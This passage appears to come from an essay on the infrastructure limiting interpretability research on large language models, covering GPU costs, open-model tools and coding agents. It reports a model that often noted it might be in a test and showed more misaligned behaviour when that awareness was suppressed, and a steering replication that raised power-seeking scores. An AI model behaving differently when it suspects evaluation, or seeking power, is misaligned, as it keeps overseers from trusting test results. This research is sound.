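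An audit of a Claude model allows a similar comparison. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card, which says that Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's own staff suppressed one internal representation of being tested and saw a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. Ivanov guesses that Apollo lacked white-box access. If he is right, Anthropic's staff could probably go further because they had permission to work with the model's internals, although Apollo may also have had too little time.

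Open models only partly make up for the secrecy around closed ones. UK AISI found that leading open models trail closed ones by months on cybersecurity tasks, so researchers can soon study an open model with similar abilities. That is enough to answer many scientific questions, but not to find out whether a particular closed model is gaming its tests.

A shortage of skilled people is harder to assess. Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Wiblin says the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Over roughly the same period, the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured widened almost fourfold, so more researchers did not by themselves lead to work on larger models. Many of the newcomers may have lacked the rarer skill of making research code run on a model split across many GPUs. A funder could test this by giving some groups extra GPU time and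 others an experienced systems engineer, then comparing what they studied and found a year later. If the groups with engineers moved to larger models and the others didn't, skills were a tighter limit than GPU time.

Researchers also have good reasons to stay with a model that already has tools and published results, and the clustering of papers on models with released SAEs fits this. This explanation is hard to separate from the infrastructure one because the tools are themselves infrastructure. Gemma Scope 2 allows a test because its SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3 came out together. If missing tools kept researchers on small models, many papers that use the release should study the largest model. If most study the smaller ones, the cause is more likely to be hardware or habit, and the choices of groups with plenty of GPUs would show which one.

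Participants in the European pilot of NDIF mostly chose the smaller models, but crashes on the largest may have put them off, so the pilot doesn't show whether they preferred small models or were just avoiding crashes.

### What coding agents have changed

Software has improved faster than any other part of the infrastructure. In March 2026, *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) still called vLLM's limits on reading and changing internal states a "critical gap". By August, several tools filled much of that gap. vLLM's built-in extraction came from demand for faster text generation, and established teams built several of the plugins, so coding agents aren't needed to explain the progress. Some gaps remain. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out that the documented version of vLLM's extraction saves activations only for the prompt, so researchers can't use it to study what happens as the model writes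 its answer.

Agents do seem to help with small, well-defined changes. Users who want a new kind of hook in vLLM-Lens have to edit its source code, which "should be easy enough for coding agents", according to the *vLLM-Lens* documentation. A small program that an agent can adapt may therefore serve researchers better than a large one designed to cover every experiment, and it's easier to maintain.

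Agents can also write the experiment itself. A reader of *Steering Towards Automated Grading Degrades Alignment* replicated its result with code written entirely by Claude. The original steering vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33. A random vector at the same setting left them at 78 and 24. The reader also tested an "evaluator-only" variant of the vector, which raised power-seeking to 42, and a "criterion-only" variant, which lowered it to 13. The reader called the work a bit rushed and had checked the code only briefly. Steering takes only a few lines of code once a model is running, so the replication is better evidence that agents save time on routine experiments than that they can manage a model spread over several machines. The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents struggled with vLLM's internals, the difficult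 part of that work.

Mistakes in hooks are a particular risk because they are easy to miss. One safeguard is to run a small model of the same design twice, once on a single GPU with ordinary PyTorch hooks and once on the distributed server, and compare the activations. An agent can use this test to correct much of its own work, which a researcher might otherwise have to check by reading the code.

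If agents made all the software free, many groups could afford to harvest activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, but storing activations from all its layers or training a full-size NLA would still be expensive. Outsiders who wanted to study a closed model would gain little from free software unless the developer let them run it.
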